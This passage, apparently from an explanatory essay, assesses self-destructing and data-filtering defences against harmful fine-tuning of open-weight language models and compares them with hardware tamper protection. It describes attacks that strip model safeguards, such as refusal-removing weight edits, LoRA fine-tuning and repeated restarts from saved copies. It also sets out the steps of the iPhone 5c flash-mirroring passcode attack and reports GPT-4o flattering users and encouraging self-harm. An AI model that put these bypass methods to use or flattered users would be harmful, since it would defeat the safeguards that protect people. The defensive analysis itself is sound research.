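where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all the possible next fragments. Feng and colleagues proved that the gradient in reinforcement learning can be no larger than a constant times the square root of the average entropy. As the entropy approaches zero, the attacker's steps shrink towards zero too.

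The self-destructing part is an addition called Token Noiser. It leaves 99% of the probability on the next fragment of the refusal and spreads the remaining 1% randomly over all other possible fragments. This hardly affects normal use. But if an attacker pushes the model away from refusing, the random part grows and the answers turn into nonsense.

The researchers attacked three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with four reinforcement learning algorithms. After the attacks, undefended models gave harmful answers to between 43% and 86% of the test questions, while models defended with Token Buncher did so for fewer than 2%. The defended models' rate rose to about 14% when the attacker's questions were phrased very differently from those used to train the defence, but adding some of these questions to the training closed the gap. Feng and colleagues warn that Token Buncher is no "silver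 bullet" and recommend combining it with a defence such as SEAM, because an attacker can begin with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Hidden, degraded or removed

A low harmfulness score after an attack can mean three different things.

| What happened | What it means for the attacker | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is hidden | The knowledge is still in the weights, but the model refuses to use it | Getting round the refusals without teaching the model anything |
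| The whole model is degraded | It answers, but badly | General tests after the attack |
| The knowledge is removed | The attacker has to teach it from the beginning | Comparing relearning with a model that never had the knowledge |

Henderson and colleagues came closest to testing whether a capability had been removed, because they compared their model with a random one, though only on gender identification. Wang and colleagues measured degradation directly with general tests after each attack.

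The evidence that CTRAP degrades a model is weaker. The main experiments measure harmful output, and the clearest sign of collapse is a sample answer that begins with a few ordinary words and then repeats "error". The training curves are hard to interpret because Yi and colleagues say the collapse loss rises when the trap activates, but by their definition a model that outputs "error" has a low collapse loss.

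To test specialist knowledge in the Token Buncher study, Feng and colleagues asked models dangerous questions in openly malicious wording. After the attacks, protected models answered 3% to 11% of the questions correctly, and undefended models answered 41% to 65%. But the undefended models had scored only about 15% before the attacks, presumably because they refused most of the questions. A low score on this test therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge, because it may be refusing to answer or producing nonsense.

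There is direct evidence that SEAM leaves harmful knowledge in the model. Wang and colleagues edited the weights to suppress refusals without any fine-tuning, and this almost always worked, with or without SEAM. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) independently reports the same weakness. Simple methods of bypassing refusals got an 8-billion-parameter SEAM model to answer most of the harmful questions in three test sets, up from almost none. TAR held up better but was also vulnerable.

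These attacks don't trigger the trap because they involve no harmful training. The capability is still in the model, like a key still in the memory of an HSM whose sensors cover only one way in.

Both groups proposed remedies. Wang and colleagues trained the SEAM model on 500 more varied refusals, which cut the success of the weight edit to about a third. Kuo and colleagues simulated the removal of refusals during training, which helped but did not restore the original level of safety. They concluded that a robust defence would have to eliminate the knowledge itself. *Deep Ignorance* takes that approach by filtering the knowledge out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

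### What independent tests of fine-tuning found

These defences were built to resist fine-tuning, but they have done much worse in outside tests than in the original ones. When Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM model on harmful data, it ended up only slightly less harmful than an undefended model.

This is hard to reconcile with the original results, in which the same kind of attack left SEAM models either safe or useless. Differences in training may be part of the explanation, since Kuo and colleagues used a different dataset and trained SEAM for four times as many steps. The method is also sensitive to its settings. In one of Wang and colleagues' own tests, making the trap term 100 times weaker let a strong attack produce a harmful model with most of its general ability intact. A developer who adopts SEAM would therefore have to test the finished model rather than rely on the published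 scores.

Feng and colleagues attacked SEAM and CTRAP models with reinforcement learning, which neither defence was designed to stop. Both became far more harmful. They also correctly answered several times as many dangerous specialist questions as before the attack, so they had not collapsed.

The broadest test continued ordinary harmful fine-tuning for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen defences and tested six on four models. Two of the six, CTRAP and SDD, were meant to make the model self-destruct. SDD trains a model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful questions (*TamperBench*, 2026). In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama 3.1, the strongest fine-tuning setting left all six defended versions almost as harmful as the undefended one.

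Some attacks reduced the model's general ability, but often too little to make it useless. The Zephyr model defended with CTRAP became highly harmful while its general score fell from 57% to 50%. The best result came from VAA, which is designed to preserve refusals and has no self-destruct mechanism. It kept Zephyr's harmfulness low throughout, but the defended model's general score was already only 43% at release, compared with 66% for the undefended version.

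Zloczower and colleagues argue that each defence relies on limited assumptions about the attacker, such as CTRAP's single simulated step, and stops working once training takes the model beyond them. The original CTRAP results already suggested this, since the harmful score on Gemma 2 had begun to climb with 400 and 500 examples. The study by Zloczower and colleagues is limited because they ran each attack once, used one dataset, measured general ability with only 600 questions, and did not test SEAM.

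SEAM might do better, because longer attacks destroyed the model in tests by Wang and colleagues. But they acknowledge that they have not tested very large models, and that future attackers might optimise for one harmful task while preserving the model's general ability. An attacker who wants help with a single weapon would have good reason to do this.

### What ordinary users would pay

Some of the drawbacks appear before anyone fine-tunes the model. Feng and colleagues compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on school-level maths problems, a broad knowledge test, and harmless questions that sound harmful.

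| Version | Maths | Broad knowledge | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89% | 57% | 98% |
| SEAM | 36% | 47% | 60% |
| CTRAP | 60% | 28% | 80% |
| Token Buncher | 88% | 56% | 96% |

These losses would put most users off SEAM and CTRAP, but the comparison comes from the Token Buncher paper, which ran these competing methods with default settings. Wang and colleagues adjusted SEAM's learning rate for each model and reported that the same Qwen model's general score fell only from 65.9 to 63.3. On Llama 2, they found that the SEAM-trained model refused fewer harmless questions than the original. Kuo and colleagues measured a moderate loss on Llama 3.1, whose score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68% to 63%.

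Users could also set off the trap by accident when fine-tuning a self-destructing model for harmless purposes, though this has not happened in the researchers' tests so far. After training on film reviews, news topics, maths problems and general instructions, SEAM models scored no more than 1.5 points below undefended ones. CTRAP's average scores on the first three of these tasks were within a point of those from ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a SEAM model on 2,000 sensitive but harmless questions, and its general score rose slightly. Even when a fifth of the training data was harmful, the score hardly changed.

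Harder cases remain untested, such as a poison control centre fine-tuning a model on questions about lethal doses, or a security company using samples of malicious code. The trap responds to the direction of the gradient, which depends on the text, not the user's intentions. Harmful text unlike the developer's chosen examples can also set it off. When Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with the other seven, the stronger attacks still destroyed the model. This helps against attackers, but it means a developer can't list in advance which legitimate projects would set off the trap.

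A user would notice a complete collapse and could start again from a saved copy, but might miss a partial one. In the SEAM experiments, the second-weakest attack lowered the model's general score from about 51 to 43, yet the model still wrote fluent refusals. A poison control centre that checked only its model's answers about poisons could miss a similar loss in everything else.

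## What does hardware have in this race that a file of weights lacks?

If a self-destructing model collapses, a user or an attacker can restore a saved copy and start again. This is impossible with an HSM, because nobody can copy the key without first getting past the sensors.

An HSM's tamper response depends on six conditions. Released weights don't fully meet any of them.

| Condition | Well-designed HSM | Released weights |
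|---|---|---|
| One copy of the secret | The readable key stays inside the package | Anyone can copy the file |
| A sensor that is always on | A battery keeps the sensors running | Only some changes to the parameters do any damage |
| Energy the attacker doesn't control | The battery is behind the mesh | The attacker runs all the computation |
| Irreversible erasure | The key is gone once the charge has drained | The damage affects one copy |
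| A different secret in each device | Each device can generate its own | Every download is identical |
| A cost for every failed attempt | The attacker loses the key | The attacker loses the computing time of one run |

Real hardware often falls short of this. Operators keep the same keys in several HSMs, and early smartcards drew their power from the attacker's reader. But a hardware designer can fix these weaknesses, while a developer who publishes weights can't stop people from copying them. An attacker who has a copy can reverse the damage and loses little when an attempt fails.

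### How a saved copy defeated a passcode limit

Hardware loses much of its advantage if an attacker can copy the memory where it records failed attempts, as Skorobogatov showed in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (2016). After five wrong passcodes, the iPhone 5c made its user wait before trying again, from five seconds at first to an hour eventually. Owners could also set it to delete all their data after ten wrong passcodes in a row.

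The key to the data depended on the passcode and on a secret number built into the phone's main processor, which no software could read. An attacker therefore had to try every passcode on that particular phone. But the phone kept its record of wrong guesses in a separate flash chip, and Skorobogatov attacked that chip:

1. He removed the chip from the circuit board, where strong epoxy held it in place, and wired it to a connector so that he could plug it in and out.
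2. He copied its eight gigabytes to a second chip, which took about 80 minutes.
3. He put the original chip back, switched the phone on and entered six passcodes.
4. He switched the phone off, moved the chip to a test board and restored every block of memory that had changed.
5. He put the chip back and entered six more passcodes. The phone no longer had any record of the first six.

He never reached the tenth guess, so the phone never deleted anything. Each round took about 90 seconds, so an attacker could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 40 hours.

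Flash memory wears out, which limited this version of the attack. A four-digit passcode takes at most 1,667 rewrites, but a six-digit one could take more than 160,000, and such chips last for only a few thousand rewrites. Skorobogatov therefore found a way to make clones that the phone would accept. Simple copies had failed because the phone also read hidden pages of memory that he had missed. With several clones ready, six guesses would take 45 seconds, so an attacker would need at most 20 hours for a four-digit passcode and about three months for a six-digit one.

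The parts cost less than $100. The FBI had been trying to get into a terrorist suspect's iPhone 5c, and in March 2016 its director dismissed the method, saying "It doesn't work".

Skorobogatov recommended a challenge-response check between the phone's processor and its memory, so that an attacker could not simply replay old contents.

Even so, every guess had to go through that one phone, six at a time, because nobody had copied the secret number in its processor. A file of weights isn't tied to a device in this way. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a drive that writes five gigabytes a second could duplicate it in about three seconds.

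The developer can't recall the copies either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

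### Why software alone cannot limit itself to one run

Cryptographers have a precise version of this problem. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) proposes a program that its user can run on only one input of their choice. The user learns the result and nothing else about the program, which then "self destructs". A digital coin could work this way, so that its owner could spend it only once.

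Software alone can't limit a program to a single input. Suppose somebody wrote a program that destroyed itself after one run. A user could save a copy beforehand, run the program on one input, and then run the copy on another. The copy is identical to the original as it was before the first run, so it contains no record of that run.

Goldwasser and colleagues supply what is missing with a very simple piece of hardware, which they call a one-time memory. It holds two keys, k₀ and k₁, and a marker bit that starts at 0. The user asks for one of the keys, and the device does the following:

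1. It checks that the marker is 0. If not, it returns an error.
2. It sets the marker to 1.
3. It outputs the requested key.

The other key is now permanently inaccessible. The device doesn't need to erase it, and because the device never reads it, the key doesn't leak through power use or radio signals. The design assumes only that nobody can reset the marker and that memory the device never reads doesn't leak.

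These memories can make any program one-time. In a simplified version, the developer scrambles the program before releasing it, so that running it requires one key for each bit of the input, and provides one memory for each bit. For a two-bit program, a user who chooses the input 10 takes k₁ from the first memory and k₀ from the second. To run the program again on 11, the user would need k₁ from the second memory, which will no longer release it. Copying the scrambled program doesn't help, because it doesn't contain the missing key.

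The attacker can't return the marker to an earlier state, as was possible with the iPhone's record of guesses. Such hardware remained theoretical for a long time. A 2022 blog post, also titled *One-Time Programs*, says that the hardware the scheme needs doesn't exist, and explores whether chips already in phones and cloud services could take its place.

For AI, the argument proves that no file of weights can limit how many times somebody fine-tunes it from its original state. A trap can ruin the copy an attacker is working on, but it can't affect the other copies or record that an attack has failed.

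The argument doesn't prove that any of those attempts will succeed. An encrypted file is just as easy to copy, but a million copies don't help anyone who lacks the key. Likewise, a thousand copies of a model that never learned a subject contain no more about it than one copy. So a developer could still publish a model that resists tampering, but its resistance can't depend on the attacker having only one chance.

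### Information that nobody can copy

The argument assumes ordinary information, but in general nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) uses this to let someone prove that they have deleted a message, and compares the proof to returning a locked safe. If you never had the safe and its key at the same time, returning the safe proves that you can't read the contents, even if you get the key later.

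In quantum encryption with certified deletion, the sender encodes an encrypted message in quantum particles. To prove deletion, the receiver measures the particles in a way that destroys the message, then sends the results back for the sender to check. The method is practical with current quantum technology, but *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026) notes that each message needs a new secret key at least as long as the message itself, so a 14-gigabyte model would need a key of at least 14 gigabytes. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to public-key encryption, including a version in which the two sides exchange only ordinary, non-quantum messages.

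Certified deletion would not help with open weights, because people who download a model to run it must be able to read its weights, and they can then save them as ordinary data. It might suit a company that stores somebody else's encrypted model and never holds the key.

### Cutting the power and freezing the memory

Attackers disable an HSM's eraser by interfering with its power, and they chill its memory so the data lasts longer. Both attacks have rough counterparts in fine-tuning.

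The damage in a self-destructing model comes from the attacker's own training steps. The attacker can therefore stop the run at any moment, the equivalent of cutting the power, and can save a copy after each step in case the next one does too much damage. But stopping the run helps the attacker less than taping over a smartcard's contact helped a thief. The tape stopped the card from recording wrong guesses while the thief went on guessing, whereas stopping a fine-tuning run prevents both further damage and further learning of the harmful task.

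The attacker instead wants to continue harmful training without losing the model's general ability, which is closer to freezing a memory chip. One way is to mix ordinary examples into the harmful ones. Another is to leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA. In *TamperBench*'s tests on 21 models, LoRA produced an average harmfulness of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.82 from training all the parameters.

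This comparison is also loose. Cold slows the loss of charge predictably, and a frozen chip needs no further attention. Ordinary examples require extra computation throughout the attack, and nobody has a formula for how much general ability they will preserve. These examples kept SEAM models from collapsing, but the models' harmfulness stayed low.

Attackers can also avoid the trap, much as they can work around a mesh. An HSM's sensors run constantly, but nothing is running in a file of weights, so a trap can do damage only if the attacker changes the parameters in a way that sets it off. Editing out a SEAM model's refusals did not set off its trap. Casper and colleagues list other kinds of tampering, such as deleting some parameters, merging the model with another, and storing parameters less precisely. They found that researchers had not yet tested these as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant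 models.

An attacker who finds a way into one copy of a model can use it on every copy, because all downloads are the same. Hardware covers can differ, since each can derive its key from its own manufacturing variation, and an attacker who learns one cover's key learns nothing about the next cover's. The attacker can also publish the altered model so nobody else has to repeat the work. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer could release several versions with different traps, but if they all had the same capability, an attacker would need to break only the weakest.

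### How failed attempts add up

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

Ten attempts give a chance of 9.6%, 69 give 50%, and 500 give 99.3%.

An attacker who wants a key from an HSM would need ten devices with the same key to make ten attempts. Few operators have that many, and after the first erasure they would probably replace the key. An attacker with a file of weights can make 500 attempts by restarting from the same file each time. If each run costs $50, that comes to $25,000, and shorter runs would cost much less.

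*TamperBench* imitates an attacker who does this. For each combination of model and attack, it tried 40 fine-tuning settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. All 21 models, including five with built-in defences, reached a harmfulness above 0.74 under at least one of the nine kinds of attack.

Many attempts in such a search damage the model, even without a trap. When the researchers removed the limit on how much ability a version could lose, the most harmful version of one undefended model, Qwen3-8B, scored 18% on the general test, down from 59%. An attacker can throw away a ruined version like this one.

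The researchers also tested the self-destruct method SDD. On two of the three models, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended level.

Attempts on the same model are not independent, because the attacker learns from each failure, so the 99% figure is not a forecast. *TamperBench* chooses each attempt's settings with a search program that uses the results of earlier attempts, so later attempts should have a better chance of succeeding.

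Dependence between attempts can also help the defender, because every attempt meets the same defence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a defence stops every kind of fine-tuning the attacker can try, and that otherwise each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The first attempt still has a 1% chance overall. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance, the attacker would have about a 99% chance of succeeding within 500 attempts. Here the chance is only about 50%, because half the time no attempt can succeed.

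A developer should therefore aim for a defence that holds against a whole class of attacks, as good ciphers do. An attacker who copies an encrypted file and guesses its 128-bit key a trillion times has only about a 3 in 10^27 chance of success. Cryptographers trust these ciphers because many experts have spent years failing to find anything much better than guessing. Self-destructing models have no such record, and outside researchers have often broken them soon after publication.

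### What a self-destructing model does better than an HSM

A self-destructing model has one advantage over any hardware. An HSM must detect the drill and then erase the key, and attackers have exploited the gap between the two. In the SEAM method of Wang and colleagues, the harmful training step itself does the damage, so detection and response are one event. An attacker can't prevent the response by cutting a wire or draining a battery, and training faster doesn't help because it also does the damage faster.

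Defenders can add that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning laborious enough to deter people. Safe makers likewise rate their safes by how long they withstand a burglar with tools.

An attacker who keeps the original file weakens both points. When the trap works, it destroys a working copy and costs the attacker one run. With independent attempts, the expected cost of the attack is

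cost of one run ÷ chance of success per run

At $50 a run and a 1% chance of success, the expected cost of breaking the defence is $5,000. That would deter a curious amateur, but not a "funded organisation" in IBM's old classification. To raise the expected cost to $1 million, the defence would have to fail only once in every 20,000 attempts. The attacker's costs could also be much lower, since Casper and colleagues note that even attacks with thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

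These defences are more valuable where the attacker has less freedom, as when a company fine-tunes its own model on customers' data. *TamperBench* includes a weak attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. Tuning a defence called Booster against this attack reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under it from 0.56 to 0.07. But every defended model tested against full-strength LoRA reached at least 0.82.

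### Leaving nothing to erase

Another approach is to never teach the model the dangerous subject. Restarting from the original file then gains the attacker nothing, because that file doesn't contain the knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. The study trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Before training, the strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two technical terms from the subject, about 8% of the total. A more selective version passed some of these documents to a small classifier, which could keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the models did as well on other subjects as one trained on unfiltered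 text.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, while defences added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of a subject. The same fine-tuning did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, which is good evidence that the knowledge was absent rather than hidden.

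Later researchers have used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power for training to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. To match a model trained without whole medical documents, it needed about 1/30. Undoing the word-by-word filtering also took 13 times as much medical text as undoing *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge after training.

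Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by combining filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. These are the results for their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters:

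| Method | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Removing individual words and phrases | 0.23 million tokens |
| Removing documents and suppressing | 2.09 million tokens |

With suppression, the attack was about 20 times as long as with document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model. But the attack still took only 2.09 million tokens, about a 10,000th of the model's training text. Processing them takes roughly 1.3 × 10^16 operations, which an H100 accelerator could do in under a minute.

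These figures are far lower than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Predicting medical text about as well as another model doesn't require the facts needed to answer expert questions. The models also differ in size, and medicine overlaps more with everyday text than specialist virology does. So it is unclear how much suppression would add to the protection in *Deep Ignorance*.

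### When the attacker supplies the knowledge

A few harmful examples may be enough to recover suppressed knowledge from a model, but if filtering kept that knowledge out of the model, the attacker has to provide the subject matter.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) shows how little protection data filtering gives if the removed material is easy to get. Protein language models learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The researchers trained models without any viral proteins, then restored nearly all of the lost performance by fine-tuning them on the missing sequences. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU and cost $47 to $79. Smaller models cost less. The fine-tuned models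 became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of what they regained on viral ones.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that an attacker could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100, assuming the attacker already has a suitable dataset. That assumption matters more than the price of the computing. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its own dataset and the accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggests that collecting good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. A truly dangerous dataset might be even harder to assemble, although nobody knows how good it would have to be.

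The attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. For the same study, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract.

Filtering the training text can keep out specialist facts, which come from a small share of that text, but it has been much less effective against general tendencies such as abusive language. Casper and colleagues add that filtering did not always work well even for specialist knowledge, citing a test on gpt-oss. They also say it may be hard to separate dangerous skills from closely related useful ones, such as attacking computer networks from defending them.

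A model that lacks knowledge of a subject but has a search tool may offer an attacker little extra help, because an attacker who can find the right papers could also read them. But the model might still explain and combine what it finds much faster than a beginner could. Casper and colleagues knew of no test that directly compared large models of this kind, on complex tasks, with ones that learned the subject in training.
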